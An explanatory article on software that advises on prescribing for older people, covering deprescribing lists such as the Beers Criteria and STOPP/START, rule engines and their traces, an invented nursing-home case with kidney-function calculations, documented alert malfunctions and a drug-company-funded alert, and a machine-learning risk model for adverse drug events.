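# Explaining Automated Medication Recommendations in the Care of Older People

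## Prescribing for older people and the software that advises on it

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician information or advice about that patient's care. Much of this software advises on medicines. It uses the diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions in the patient's record to produce recommendations to start, stop, change or avoid a medicine. A recommendation or warning that appears while the prescriber is working in the record is called an alert. The prescriber is the person with legal authority to order the medicine, usually a doctor but in some places a nurse or pharmacist. The prescriber can act on the alert or override it by going ahead despite it.

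The prescriber needs reasons for either choice. An explanation describes how or why the system produced its recommendation. A justification gives the reasons why a treatment decision is right for the individual patient, and the prescriber must be able to defend that decision.

### Why prescribing gets harder with age

People in their eighties rarely have just one disease. Each disease has its own guideline recommending different drugs, so prescriptions accumulate. Polypharmacy, the use of several medicines at once, has no agreed definition, but Chen and Tao (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–driven risk prediction of polypharmacy in older adults*, cite the World Health Organization's usual threshold of five or more medicines in routine use. They put the prevalence above 30% among older people in Europe and at 50% or more in some long-term care facilities.

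Polypharmacy is still rising in the United States. HealthDay's *Polypharmacy of Prescription Medications Increased for U.S. Older Adults* (2026) reports on work by Dima Qato and colleagues at the University of Southern California, who compared two waves of a national study of people aged 62 to 85. Polypharmacy with prescription medicines rose from 31.0% in 2015–2016 to 35.7% in 2021–2023, while the share of people on a combination with a potentially major interaction fell from 25.7% to 22.3%. The number of medicines a person takes is therefore a crude measure of danger. Chen and Tao likewise write that some patients do well on a long list of well-supported treatments, while others come to serious harm on two or three drugs that interact badly.

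The liver and kidneys also clear drugs more slowly in old age, so a dose that suited someone at 70 can build up in the blood at 86. Doctors monitor kidney function by measuring blood levels of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys filter out. The level rises when the kidneys slow down. But a thin old person has little muscle and makes little creatinine, so a result inside the laboratory's normal range can hide poor kidney function.

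Frailty, a loss of physical reserve, makes small upsets more dangerous. A sleeping pill that leaves a healthy 50-year-old groggy can make a frail 86-year-old fall, and the fall may do more harm than the insomnia did. Dementia adds to the risk because the patient may not be able to report dizziness or a bad night. People with dementia also receive more of the drugs that impair thinking. Annie Yang and colleagues at Yale linked a national survey to Medicare claims for 4,842 people aged 65 or older. They found potentially inappropriate prescriptions for brain-active drugs in 25.1% of people with dementia, compared with 17.0% of those with normal cognition, according to HealthDay's *Many Older Adults Receive Potentially Inappropriate CNS-Active Meds* (2026).

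Life expectancy also matters, because a preventive medicine may take years to bring any benefit, and a patient with a year or two to live gets only the side effects. Elderly-care physicians interviewed for the Dutch study *Digitale beslisondersteuning in de ouderenzorg* (van Beek, Hassan and Rijken, 2026) describe the trade-off using the example of anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes). Guidelines clearly support the treatment, but in someone who keeps falling, the risk of a serious bleed counts against it. Trials do not settle such cases because they have mostly excluded these patients. One physician complained that researchers exclude her patient group from nearly everything. The physicians value guidelines but also depart from them on purpose, because the right care depends so heavily on the particular person and the circumstances.

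### Lists of medicines to avoid

Geriatricians have tried to fill the gap with expert-agreed lists. Their central term is "potentially inappropriate medication", which means a medicine whose risks usually outweigh its benefits in older people, or in older people with a given condition. The word "potentially" matters because a patient may still have a reason to take the medicine. In the Yale data, only 11.4% of the people who received such brain-active prescriptions in 2021 lacked a clinical indication for them, so most had some reason for the drug, though not necessarily a good one. When a medicine no longer does more good than harm, the remedy is deprescribing, which means reducing or stopping it in a planned and supervised way.

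Deprescribing across a whole country is slow. Mark Olfson and colleagues at Columbia University tracked US prescriptions for benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, among people aged 65 and over. HealthDay's *Benzodiazepine Use Has Plateaued in Older Adults* (2026) reports that use fell from 14.1 to 11.5 per 100 people between 2015 and 2019, then stayed flat through 2024. Dispensing by long-term care pharmacies, which supply nursing homes, rose from 0.46 to 0.85 per 100 over the decade.

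The best-known list began in nursing homes. Firebaugh (2026), in *Medications-Beers Criteria*, dates it to 1991, when the physician Mark Beers drew up a set of medicines to avoid in nursing-home residents. The American Geriatrics Society took it over in 2011 and has aimed at an update every three years since 2012. The latest full edition is the *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®* (2023), by the society's expert panel. It has five parts, which HIGN, a geriatric nursing institute, sets out as follows:

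- medicines that are potentially inappropriate for older adults in general;
- medicines to avoid in people with certain diseases or syndromes;
- medicines to use with caution;
- combinations that may interact harmfully;
- medicines to avoid, or to dose differently, when the kidneys work poorly.

An update to the Beers Criteria was planned for 2026, according to *Marking 35 Years of the Beers Criteria* (2026) from PharMerica, a pharmacy company that serves long-term care. The American Geriatrics Society's *AGS Beers Criteria Feedback Survey* asks clinicians for comments to inform a revision, but no new edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The society's late-summer newsletter (American Geriatrics Society, 2026) lists two new position statements among the year's publications, one of them on generative AI in the care of older adults, but does not mention revised criteria. In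 July 2025, the society published a companion list of alternatives, which *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing* (2025) presents as a guide to safer options. The Regenstrief Institute's *American Geriatrics Society unveils updated alternatives to potentially harmful medications* (2025) notes the list's strong emphasis on non-drug treatments. This is useful to a prescriber who agrees that a sleeping pill should be stopped and needs something to offer in its place.

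European doctors more often use STOPP/START. STOPP (Screening Tool of Older Persons' Prescriptions) covers medicines to avoid, and START (Screening Tool to Alert to Right Treatment) covers treatments that prescribers often wrongly leave out. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* (O'Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues, 2023) presents the current third version, which has 190 criteria. A European panel chose them through four rounds of Delphi voting, a method in which experts rate proposals repeatedly until they converge. According to a 2023 summary of the same title on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, STOPP has 133 criteria and START has 57, up from 80 and 34 in the second version.

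Some of these criteria apply to any medicine. The first two entries in *Criterios STOPP (Screening Tool of Older Persons´ Prescriptions), versión 3*, the Spanish translation by @roanelSP, cover any medicine without a clinical indication and any medicine taken for longer than its recommended duration, if that duration is well defined. Applying either one requires knowing why the patient started the drug.

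Expert panels developed the Beers Criteria and STOPP/START by reviewing evidence and voting, not by fitting a model to patient data. Chen and Tao are therefore mistaken in calling them "classic statistical models" based mostly on logistic regression, an error that matters to anyone who wants to know the basis for an alert. *2023 AGS Update on Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use in Older Adults* (2023), a summary in *American Family Physician*, describes a panel of 12 that voted repeatedly on the Beers update, and grades the result as level 5 evidence, the grade for expert opinion. The American Geriatrics Society cautions that the criteria do not replace professional medical care.

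Software that simply applies a list can also flag a great deal of ordinary treatment. esanum's *Medikation im Alter* summarises a 2026 analysis by Degen and colleagues, who applied a different list, the German FORTA, to more than 50,000 people aged 60 to 74. They found potentially inappropriate medication in 26.1% and a missing treatment in 19.1%. Yet they advised against concentrating medication reviews on patients with high blood pressure, partly because FORTA classes every second- and third-line blood-pressure drug as potentially inappropriate.

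### Who prescribes and who holds the facts

In a hospital, the people and the data are close together. Ward doctors order medicines electronically, pharmacists check the orders, nurses give the drugs and watch the patient, and laboratory results come back within hours. But the ward team often lacks the patient's history. They may have met the patient only yesterday, and the reason for a tablet started six years ago may be in another institution's files.

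A general practitioner has more of the patient's history and usually issues the repeat prescriptions, but sees the patient only occasionally and depends on letters from specialists. Decisions made by one doctor do not always reach the other. NVKG, the Dutch society of clinical geriatricians, has put this problem on its research agenda for 2026 to 2028, asking how digital technology might keep doctors from restarting a medicine that a colleague stopped on purpose and help them stop short-term medicines on time.

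The nursing home is the hardest setting of the three. In many countries the prescriber works elsewhere, visits on certain days and otherwise decides by telephone or with remote access to the record. Nurses and care assistants see when a resident is drowsy at breakfast or unsteady at night. A consultant pharmacist goes through the charts and sends suggestions to the prescriber, and in US homes must review every resident's medicines at least once a month. So the person who signs the order may be the one who has seen the resident least. In the United States, that person is also less and less often a physician. In Olfson's benzodiazepine data, advanced practice clinicians, such as nurse practitioners, rose from 14.3% of prescribers in 2015 to 30.1% in 2024.

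Dutch homes have the advantage of elderly-care physicians, who have specialist training in this population and commonly work in the home itself. Even so, information about residents is scattered. Several respondents told van Beek and colleagues that their organisation runs two record systems, one for the doctors and therapists and another for the care staff. Much of the important information is in free text, and one physician said that she often learns more from a chat with the carers than from the file. A recommendation depends on the quality of the record behind it, and if falls are recorded in one system and prescriptions in the other, the software may never connect them.

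### What is in use in 2026

Decision support for medicines now comes in three broad forms. The oldest uses written rules, many taken from lists like Beers and STOPP/START. The second uses statistical or machine-learning models to estimate a patient's risk of harm. Chen and Tao find these models' predictions promising, but mostly in retrospective data, and few studies measure what happens to patients. They want a pharmacist to check the output in any case. The newest form uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

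Hospitals are furthest along. Van Beek and colleagues showed their respondents the example of a Dutch hospital tool that works inside the patient record and advises on blood thinners around an operation. It bases its advice on the patient's bleeding and clotting risks, current anticoagulant and kidney function, and sends the advice to the thrombosis service to check. In general practice, some of the new software deals with paperwork that also shapes prescribing. Nivel's *Inzet en behoefte aan AI-ondersteunde digitale toepassingen onder huisartsenpraktijken neemt toe* describes applications that summarise incoming medical letters and pick out the conclusion and the treatment plan.

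The best recent evidence on nursing homes comes from a Dutch study by van Beek and colleagues, which Nivel, a health-services research institute, carried out with Verenso, the elderly-care physicians' association. Between May 2025 and January 2026 they interviewed ten of these physicians, collected 120 questionnaires, some incomplete, and held three focus groups with fifteen participants. Of the 105 respondents who answered the question about digital decision support, 86 (82%) said they do not use it when they make a diagnosis or choose a treatment. The other 19 use it occasionally. Ten of them named what they use, mostly risk calculators and the decision trees in guidelines, and three of the ten were not sure that these counted as decision support.

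Of the 86 non-users, 84% said that they did not know of any such system and 31% that their organisation had none. None ticked the boxes for practical or ethical objections, so hostility does not explain the low figure. The sample was self-selected, through a newsletter and LinkedIn, so it may well lean towards doctors interested in the subject, and use among Dutch elderly-care physicians as a whole could be even lower.

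About half of the respondents use ChatGPT at least occasionally for the same purposes. On these figures, more of them have consulted a general chatbot than a system built for clinical decisions. Users of AI tools typically ask about treatment options, check contraindications or get help wording a letter. Only 21% of respondents said that their organisation had a policy on AI in care, while 40% said that it had none and 38% did not know. One respondent mentioned a code of conduct that permits Microsoft's Copilot but forbids ChatGPT.

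For medicines, the physicians in the interviews saw most value in warnings about interactions, doses and abnormal laboratory values, and in software that gathers the relevant information before a medication review. They would accept suggestions about treatment if it was clear how the software had arrived at them. One said that she would not obey a system that told her what to do, but would welcome a clear display of the factors so that she could decide with the patient. Seventy per cent of respondents rated complete and up-to-date records as extremely important for such a system to work. They also had concerns, most often that doctors would stop thinking for themselves (17 mentions) and that advice would push complex patients into guidelines that do not fit them (16). Nine raised concerns about advice that was unreliable or had no clear basis.

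Reports from US nursing homes offer less evidence and come from executives, but they describe a similar situation. At a conference that Skilled Nursing News covered in autumn 2026, Owen Hammond, president of the nursing-home operator Cascadia Healthcare, said his company plans to put administrative efficiency first. Its clinical tools are not yet fully integrated, and he expects them to focus on preventing falls, catching harmful drug interactions and identifying residents who are lonely or depressed. Tom McClelland, technology chief of another operator, CarDon & Associates, said that homes still get faxes and that residents still arrive on a Friday night with a stack of paper on their chest. He added that some software vendors hold on to the data and make it hard for AI tools to access.

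### A constructed example

The following case is invented. A nursing-home resident is 86 years old and weighs 52 kg. The record contains these facts:

- two falls in the past three months;
- zolpidem, a sleeping pill meant for short-term use, 5 mg every night for four years;
- duloxetine, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for nerve pain, which is its purpose here;
- creatinine of 1.24 mg/dL this week, against 0.90 mg/dL eight months ago.

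The creatinine has risen by 38%. In a person this old and light, this is more worrying than it looks, because it is a sign that the kidneys now clear some drugs considerably more slowly than at the last test. The falls could have many causes, and the zolpidem, the duloxetine or both may be among them.

The decision support system recommends tapering the zolpidem (lowering the dose in steps instead of stopping it all at once) and reconsidering the duloxetine. The second recommendation is less specific, since the prescriber could lower the dose, switch to another painkiller or leave the drug unchanged. The facts above don't show how well the resident sleeps, how bad the nerve pain is without treatment, or whether the falls happened at night, so an off-site prescriber will have to ask the nurses.

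## Recommendations from written rules and what the rules can explain

To build decision support from written rules, a pharmacist or doctor takes a criterion from a source such as the Beers Criteria, turns it into conditions a computer can test, and adds a message that prescribers see when the conditions are met. A program called a rule engine tests those conditions against a patient's record. Because the reasoning is written down in advance, the system's recommendations are easier to explain than those of most other systems. But the explanation can be wrong if the rule or the record is wrong.

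### From a criterion to a coded rule

The *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®* advises against zolpidem for people with a history of falls or fractures unless safer alternatives are not available. A geriatrician can apply that sentence as it stands, but a programmer must first decide how to encode it. A "history of falls" could mean a diagnosis code, an incident report or a line in the nursing notes. The criterion gives no period, so the programmer has to choose how many months to look back. "Zolpidem" has to become a list of product codes. The clause about safer alternatives matches no field in an ordinary record, so the programmer will probably leave it out of the rule's conditions and mention it only in the message, if at all.

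Some hospitals have a formal procedure for these decisions. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes one in which pharmacists draft rules from guidelines, product information and clinical practice. The clinical pharmacy team and a committee that includes physicians and pharmacologists then validate the conditions, the seriousness of the alert and the suggested action. The resulting conditions are concrete, such as a blood potassium threshold of 5 mmol/L, a metformin dose above 1,000 mg three times a day, or an age over 75.

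The engine then handles every rule in much the same way:

1. An event starts the check, such as a new order or a new laboratory result.
2. The engine retrieves the fields that the rule needs from the record.
3. It compares the codes for the patient's medicines and diagnoses with the lists in the rule.
4. It calculates any derived values, such as age or kidney function.
5. It tests each condition. If all of them hold, the rule fires and the message appears. If one fails, the rule stays silent.

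The hospital ordering system in *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* checks each order when a physician submits it and returns any alerts before the order goes through. This suits new prescriptions, but the resident in the constructed example has taken the same zolpidem for four years, so her system also needs to run checks when a blood result arrives or on a fixed schedule.

A rule can be very short. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* evaluates an alert with two conditions: the prescriber orders a drug from a list, and an earlier heart tracing showed a QTc interval of 500 milliseconds or more, a sign that the drug could set off a dangerous heart rhythm.

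### The rule trace

A rule trace is a display of the rule that fired and the patient data that satisfied it. For the resident, a system that had coded the 2023 Beers Criteria could show three:

| Rule | Data that satisfied it | Advice in the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Zolpidem with a history of falls | Zolpidem 5 mg nightly; two falls in three months | Avoid unless safer alternatives are not available |
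| Antidepressant of duloxetine's class with a history of falls | Duloxetine; two falls in three months | Avoid unless safer alternatives are not available |
| Duloxetine with creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min | Duloxetine; clearance of 27 mL/min, from this week's creatinine | Avoid |

Another Beers rule, on taking three or more drugs that act on the brain, stays silent because the record lists only two.

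Such a trace is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the output. The engine tested only these conditions, and if any one of them had failed, that alert would not have appeared. The trace is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the software generates it from the rule it has just run. A description written in a manual years earlier may not match that rule.

A faithful trace can still support bad advice. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which a rule identified a drug but mishandled how the patient took it. Several organisations had an alert that suggested a beta-blocker for certain heart patients who were not on one. It did not appear for patients using timolol eye drops for glaucoma, because timolol is a beta-blocker and the rule did not distinguish drops from tablets. Another alert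 recommended blood-level monitoring for patients on cyclosporine. Transplant patients taking the drug need this monitoring, but people using it as eye drops for dry eyes do not. A trace would have correctly listed cyclosporine as the reason for the alert. The prescribers noticed the mistake, and one typed "cyclosporine is eye drops!" when overriding the alert.

A rule can also fire correctly when nobody needs to do anything. At University Hospitals Leuven, pharmacists screen the alerts before doctors see them. *Development and implementation of "Check of Medication Appropriateness" (CMA)* reports that the pharmacists checked 39,481 alerts over 18 months, sent an electronic note for 7% and made a phone call for 1.6%. They did not contact the prescriber about the remaining alerts, more than 90% of the total.

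### One resident, two creatinine results

The limit of 30 for duloxetine refers to creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. Prescribers commonly calculate it with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

Clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 for women / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

The resident is a woman of 86 who weighs 52 kg, so the top line is 54 × 52 × 0.85, or 2,386.8. This week's creatinine of 1.24 makes the bottom line 89.28, and the result is about 27. The creatinine from eight months ago, 0.90, makes the bottom line 64.8, and the result is about 37. (If she was still 85 at the earlier test, that adds less than one unit.)

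The two results fall on opposite sides of the limit, so the duloxetine rule fires with this week's value but not with the old one. The engine works correctly in both cases. If this week's blood test had not been done, or if the result had arrived by fax and nobody had entered it, the system would have used the old value of 0.90 and flagged no kidney problem.

Excluding old test results does not necessarily prevent this. *Physicians' use of computerized clinical decision supports to improve medication management* (Alagiakrishnan, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in Edmonton, Canada, that combined the 2012 Beers Criteria with the Cockcroft–Gault formula and required measurements from the past 12 months. The resident's creatinine result, at eight months old, would have been recent enough for that system to use.

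The recorded weight can be out of date too. If the resident had lost weight and the record still showed 59 kg, this week's creatinine would give a clearance just above 30 and no alert. Recording her as a man would also prevent the alert, since the formula gives about 31 for a man with the same values. The choice of formula matters even more. The MDRD equation, which does not use body weight, gives a little over 40 for the same woman. Some of the Edmonton physicians considered Cockcroft–Gault more accurate than MDRD.

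Each value therefore needs its own date, because the alert's time stamp shows only when the calculation was made, not when someone drew the blood or weighed the resident. Dates also let the prescriber see a trend. The formula assumes a stable creatinine level, and if hers is still climbing, her true clearance is lower than 27. A prescriber who sees both results with their dates has good reason to repeat the test and ask the nurses whether she has been drinking enough.

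Missing values are harder to handle than old ones. The engine can treat an unknown clearance as normal and give no warning, or it can prompt the doctor for the missing figure. To avoid missed warnings, the Edmonton system prompted for height, weight and creatinine, but the physicians found the repeated requests so irritating that the team switched off all the kidney alerts until it could rewrite the rules.

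Some settings lack the data that the rules need. *Potentially inappropriate medications in older outpatients with depression* applied the 2023 Beers Criteria to hospital prescriptions, but had to leave out the whole kidney section because the outpatients' kidney results were unavailable. That omission matters for patients with depression because the section includes a kidney limit for duloxetine, an antidepressant.

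### What the trace leaves out

None of the three traces includes the reason for the prescription. The resident takes duloxetine for nerve pain, but neither duloxetine rule has a condition about the drug's purpose. The Beers panel acknowledges that some patients should be exempt from a criterion, and that software often can't identify them because the electronic data lack diagnoses, the purpose of prescribing or kidney function. Wright and his co-authors point out that a medicine's route can sometimes be used to infer its purpose, as with the eye drops. Route doesn't help with duloxetine, because patients swallow it for both depression and pain.

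The record may also lack a diagnosis. The Beers Criteria advise against zolpidem in people with dementia or cognitive impairment, separately from the criterion on falls. If the resident's memory has been failing for a year but nobody has entered a diagnosis, that rule isn't triggered, and the prescriber can't see from the other traces that it might have applied. The medicines list can also be incomplete. One of the Edmonton physicians warned that alerts sometimes fail to appear because doctors don't always update the list.

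In 2023 the Beers panel moved drugs that few Americans use, including the sleeping pills flurazepam and quazepam, out of its main tables to make the tables easier to read. The panel still considers these drugs potentially inappropriate, but a system built only from the main tables would flag zolpidem and miss flurazepam. The panel suggests that these drugs may need extra attention in countries where they are more common.

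The three alerts look alike on screen, but the strength of the evidence behind them differs a good deal. For zolpidem and falls, the panel rates the evidence as high quality and the recommendation as strong. For duloxetine's class and falls, it also makes a strong recommendation, but on moderate evidence that it calls mixed. The kidney criterion for duloxetine has moderate evidence and a weak recommendation, which in the panel's grading means that the harms may not outweigh the benefits. Only one other drug in the kidney table has that grade. The kidney limit was set because of nausea and diarrhoea, but a prescriber who saw "duloxetine, clearance 27, avoid" next to a record of two falls could easily assume that it was set because of falls.

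Designers can choose whether to show the grades. The Edmonton messages included the strength of the recommendation, the quality of the evidence and a link to a summary. Doctors checked the evidence or teaching material for about 15% of alerts.

Exceptions are the hardest part of a written rule to code. The Beers panel calls its criteria a "blunt instrument" and says that it cannot set out every special case. The panel uses "avoid" to mean avoid except in unusual circumstances, such as when a safer drug has already failed. The criteria also do not apply in hospice or at the end of life. Experienced prescribers know about these exceptions, but an alert that shows only "avoid" looks more like a prohibition than the panel intended.

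The trace also contains nothing about alternatives, which the prescriber needs next. If she stops the duloxetine, the nerve pain may come back. Under the same kidney table, gabapentin and pregabalin need a lower dose at the resident's level of kidney function, ibuprofen and similar drugs should be avoided, and tramadol is restricted. The falls criterion also restricts opioids and antiepileptics such as gabapentin. Almost any common replacement would trigger its own alert, so it is sensible to recommend reconsidering duloxetine but perhaps not stopping it.

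### When the rules break

The rules discussed so far have at least worked as written. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four alerts that malfunctioned at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts were missing or surplus by comparing the actual count with what a statistical model predicted from normal periods.

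| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and the rule still looked for 40 | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking status but left the values blank, so the rule could never fire | 176,708 missing alerts over 850 days |
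| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade interfered with the code that processes reminders | 859,182 surplus alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | After a server restart, an outside service listed no drugs in the antiplatelet class | 69,592 surplus alerts over 19 days |

These are counts of alerts, not patients, and one patient can set off the same alert many times. The amiodarone case shows how easily a fault can stay hidden. Patients who already took the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients got no alerts, but the rule applied only after a year on the drug, so nothing visibly changed for the first year. The code changed in November 2009, and Wright discovered the fault by accident in February 2013 while demonstrating the system to other researchers. The team then plotted all 201 active alerts over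 time, and the gap in the alerts for lead tests was immediately obvious.

Users notice surplus alerts much faster than missing ones. After the upgrade, the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy showed suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears, and users complained immediately. They also reported the antiplatelet fault almost at once, though the technical teams took weeks to find the cause. A trace would have helped there, because "no antiplatelet drug on the medication list" is obviously wrong next to a list with aspirin on it. But a trace is only available for an alert that has appeared. A doctor who gets no reminder about a thyroid test has nothing on the screen to question, so the hospital has to look for missing alerts by monitoring how often each alert fires.

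The same researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software at US hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and none was totally confident that their procedures would catch every fault before it reached a user. The respondents were a small group of volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't establish how common malfunctions are, but it makes it unlikely that the Boston hospital was a special case. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright, Ai and colleagues later found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. The causes included changed codes, upgrades and badly conceived rules.

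When the Boston team tried to reconstruct what had happened to the lead rule, the change log had no entry for it since 2006, although someone had clearly edited it after that. A fault in the automatic audit log made the sequence of edits impossible to recover from it, so the team had to restore old backup tapes. If a child had been harmed in those 850 days, the hospital could not easily have established which version of the rule was running, let alone who had changed it.

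### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied electronic health records to doctors across the United States. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted that it had asked for and received kickbacks from a major opioid maker. For nearly $1 million, it created a pain alert meant to get doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promoted the alert to the opioid maker as a good return on its investment.

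The settlement also covered thirteen other arrangements with drug companies. The government alleged that in these arrangements, companies helped choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions for showing it, and in some cases drafted its wording. Practice Fusion did not admit these civil claims, and no court ruled on them. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes that the settlement identified the opioid maker only as "Pharma Co. X". MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* cites court documents that put the number of alerts at more than 230 million between 2016 and 2019.

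The pain alert had not malfunctioned. A trace of it could have listed the patient's data and the conditions accurately, and it would have been faithful. The problem was who had chosen the conditions and why, which no trace records. Such an alert could harm someone like the resident. She has nerve pain and her painkiller is under review, so advice about pain would seem natural, but the Beers Criteria advise against opioids for people who have fallen, except in severe acute pain.

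If the screen had named the alert's author and funder, Practice Fusion's users would have known that an opioid company's marketing department had helped to design the advice. Some doctors might have followed it anyway, but they would have known to look for a second source. In addition to disclosure, the Department of Justice's agreement required an independent organisation to approve any further sponsored alert before use.

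It is not always easy to tell who wrote a rule. *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* describes how Denver Health, a US health system, took rules from a commercial supplier and modified them for local use, so each of those rules had two authors. Sometimes users can't see the rules at all. *Evaluation of Beers Criteria Implementation in the Community Pharmacy Setting* compared a pharmacy system's warnings with the Beers Criteria and found similar but not identical warnings for 74% of the dispensed drugs. The system drew on Beers to some extent, but the algorithms behind its alerts for older adults were not available, so the researchers could compare only the warnings.

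A version number reveals a different kind of error, the use of outdated rules. The 2019 Beers Criteria advised against the anticoagulant apixaban when clearance was below 25, but the 2023 edition dropped that advice because newer evidence supported the drug's use. The 2023 edition also added a kidney warning for baclofen, a muscle relaxant. A system still running the 2019 rules would give the old apixaban warning and miss the one for baclofen, though its traces would be faithful to the rules it applied. The edition can matter in research too. *Medication Safety Gaps in Older Adults Across Outpatient and Inpatient Care*, a study from Peru, rechecked its patients against the 2023 changes to see whether they would alter the original classification.

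The date of the last change to a rule is mainly useful to the people who maintain it. In Boston, a reliable date on the lead rule would have helped the team find the undocumented edit and know which backup to restore. Comparing the date on the amiodarone rule with the date of the new drug code would have shown that nobody had checked the rule since the code changed. Prescribers were unlikely to notice either fault from a date on the screen, because the lead alert had stopped appearing and the amiodarone alert still appeared only for patients whose records held the old code.

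## Recommendations from risk models and how they are explained

People choose the conditions that trigger a written rule, but software builds a risk model by comparing the records of thousands of past patients, some of whom came to harm. It works out which facts tended to precede the harm and produces a formula or program that turns a new patient's record into a probability, such as a 26% chance of an adverse drug event (harm caused by a medicine) in the next 90 days. If a prescriber asks why the figure is so high, the system has no rule trace to display, so developers have to produce an explanation some other way. Researchers disagree about whether the usual ways are good enough.

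### How a model learns from records

For each past patient, the developer picks a date, called the index date. The model uses what was in the patient's record by then to predict an outcome after that date. The outcome might be any recorded adverse drug event, or only a hospital admission that doctors attributed to a medicine.

Developers then have to convert the records into numbers. According to Chen and Tao, developers usually turn each diagnosis or drug class into a column of zeros and ones, put laboratory values on a common scale, and either estimate missing results or mark them as missing.

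Logistic regression is the simplest of the common models:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of harm, each x is an input, and training chooses the weights b that best fit the past outcomes. Each input has one weight, the same for every patient, so a person can read the whole model. A random forest builds hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and averages their predictions. It can pick up combinations, such as a sedative that raises the predicted risk more in someone who has already fallen, but it has too many trees for a person to follow. Gradient boosting also uses many trees, and builds each new one to correct the errors of those before it.

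Developers test the model on patients whose data they held back from training. They usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had an event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

### A test on 7,505 outpatients

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Adverse Drug Events in Older Adults*, compared these three kinds of model at a university hospital in Daegu, South Korea. Their sample was 7,505 outpatients aged 65 or over from 2016 to 2025, of whom 366 (4.9%) had a recorded adverse drug event within 90 days. The paper's subject is polypharmacy, but 39% of the sample took four medicines or fewer. The models trained on 80% of the patients and produced these results on the other 20%:

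| Model | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Events caught | Flagged patients who had an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.705 (0.634–0.776) | 58.9% | 9.6% |
| Random forest | 0.704 (0.632–0.775) | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 0.676 (0.603–0.748) | 46.6% | 10.0% |

The intervals overlap so much that the AUROCs give no reason to prefer any of the three models. Kim and colleagues favour the random forest, partly because it had the highest accuracy (81%), although a program that flagged nobody would have been correct for 95% of these patients.

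The test group contained about 1,500 people and 73 events. The random forest flagged roughly 280 people, 34 of whom had an event, and missed the other 39 events. That could be good enough for deciding whose medicines a pharmacist should review first, the use Kim and colleagues propose. They note that earlier models of this kind had AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.75, so theirs is typical.

The predicted percentages look wrong. The study flagged patients whose predicted risk was at least 50%, but only 12% of the patients the random forest flagged had an event. The random forest's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.170. Lower scores are better, and predicting a 4.9% risk for every patient would have scored about 0.05. Kim and colleagues call the agreement between predicted and observed risks acceptable, which is hard to reconcile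 with these figures. The model may still rank patients usefully, but a prescriber who took a displayed "60%" literally would be badly misled.

The model learned to predict only recorded harm, and the authors acknowledge that mild or undocumented events may be missing. They have not yet tested the models at another hospital.

The researchers explained the random forest with SHAP, the best-known feature attribution method, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs. The number of medicines contributed most to the model's predictions, followed by low sodium, diabetes, the overall burden of disease, and high blood pressure. This ranking is a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour across all patients. *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies* distinguishes this from a local explanation, which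 describes the model's output for a single patient.

Even a global ranking needs careful interpretation. Creatinine came sixth, chronic kidney disease ninth and estimated kidney filtration eleventh. All three reflect kidney function, so its importance is split among them and each looks less important than kidney function probably is.

### Why a score is not advice to change a medicine

The Daegu model's 14 inputs include the number of medicines a resident takes, but not which ones. Replacing the resident's zolpidem with a vitamin tablet would leave her score unchanged. In the logistic regression, each additional medicine multiplies the odds of an event by about 1.095, whatever the medicine is. Stopping an anticoagulant that prevents strokes would therefore lower her predicted risk as much as stopping the zolpidem.

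The number of medicines a patient takes is also a marker of illness. Patients on ten or more had an event rate of 12.5%, compared with 2.4% for those on four or fewer. But they were about six years older on average, and 20.5% of them had chronic kidney disease, compared with 1.0% of the other group. Some of the extra risk comes from the diseases, which would remain if the drugs were stopped.

Low sodium is more useful as a clue. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may reflect frailty, chronic illness or the effects of medicines. Duloxetine can lower sodium, so if the resident's result were low, seeing it in the explanation might prompt the prescriber to review the duloxetine. But the prescriber would have to make that connection, because the model has no input for duloxetine.

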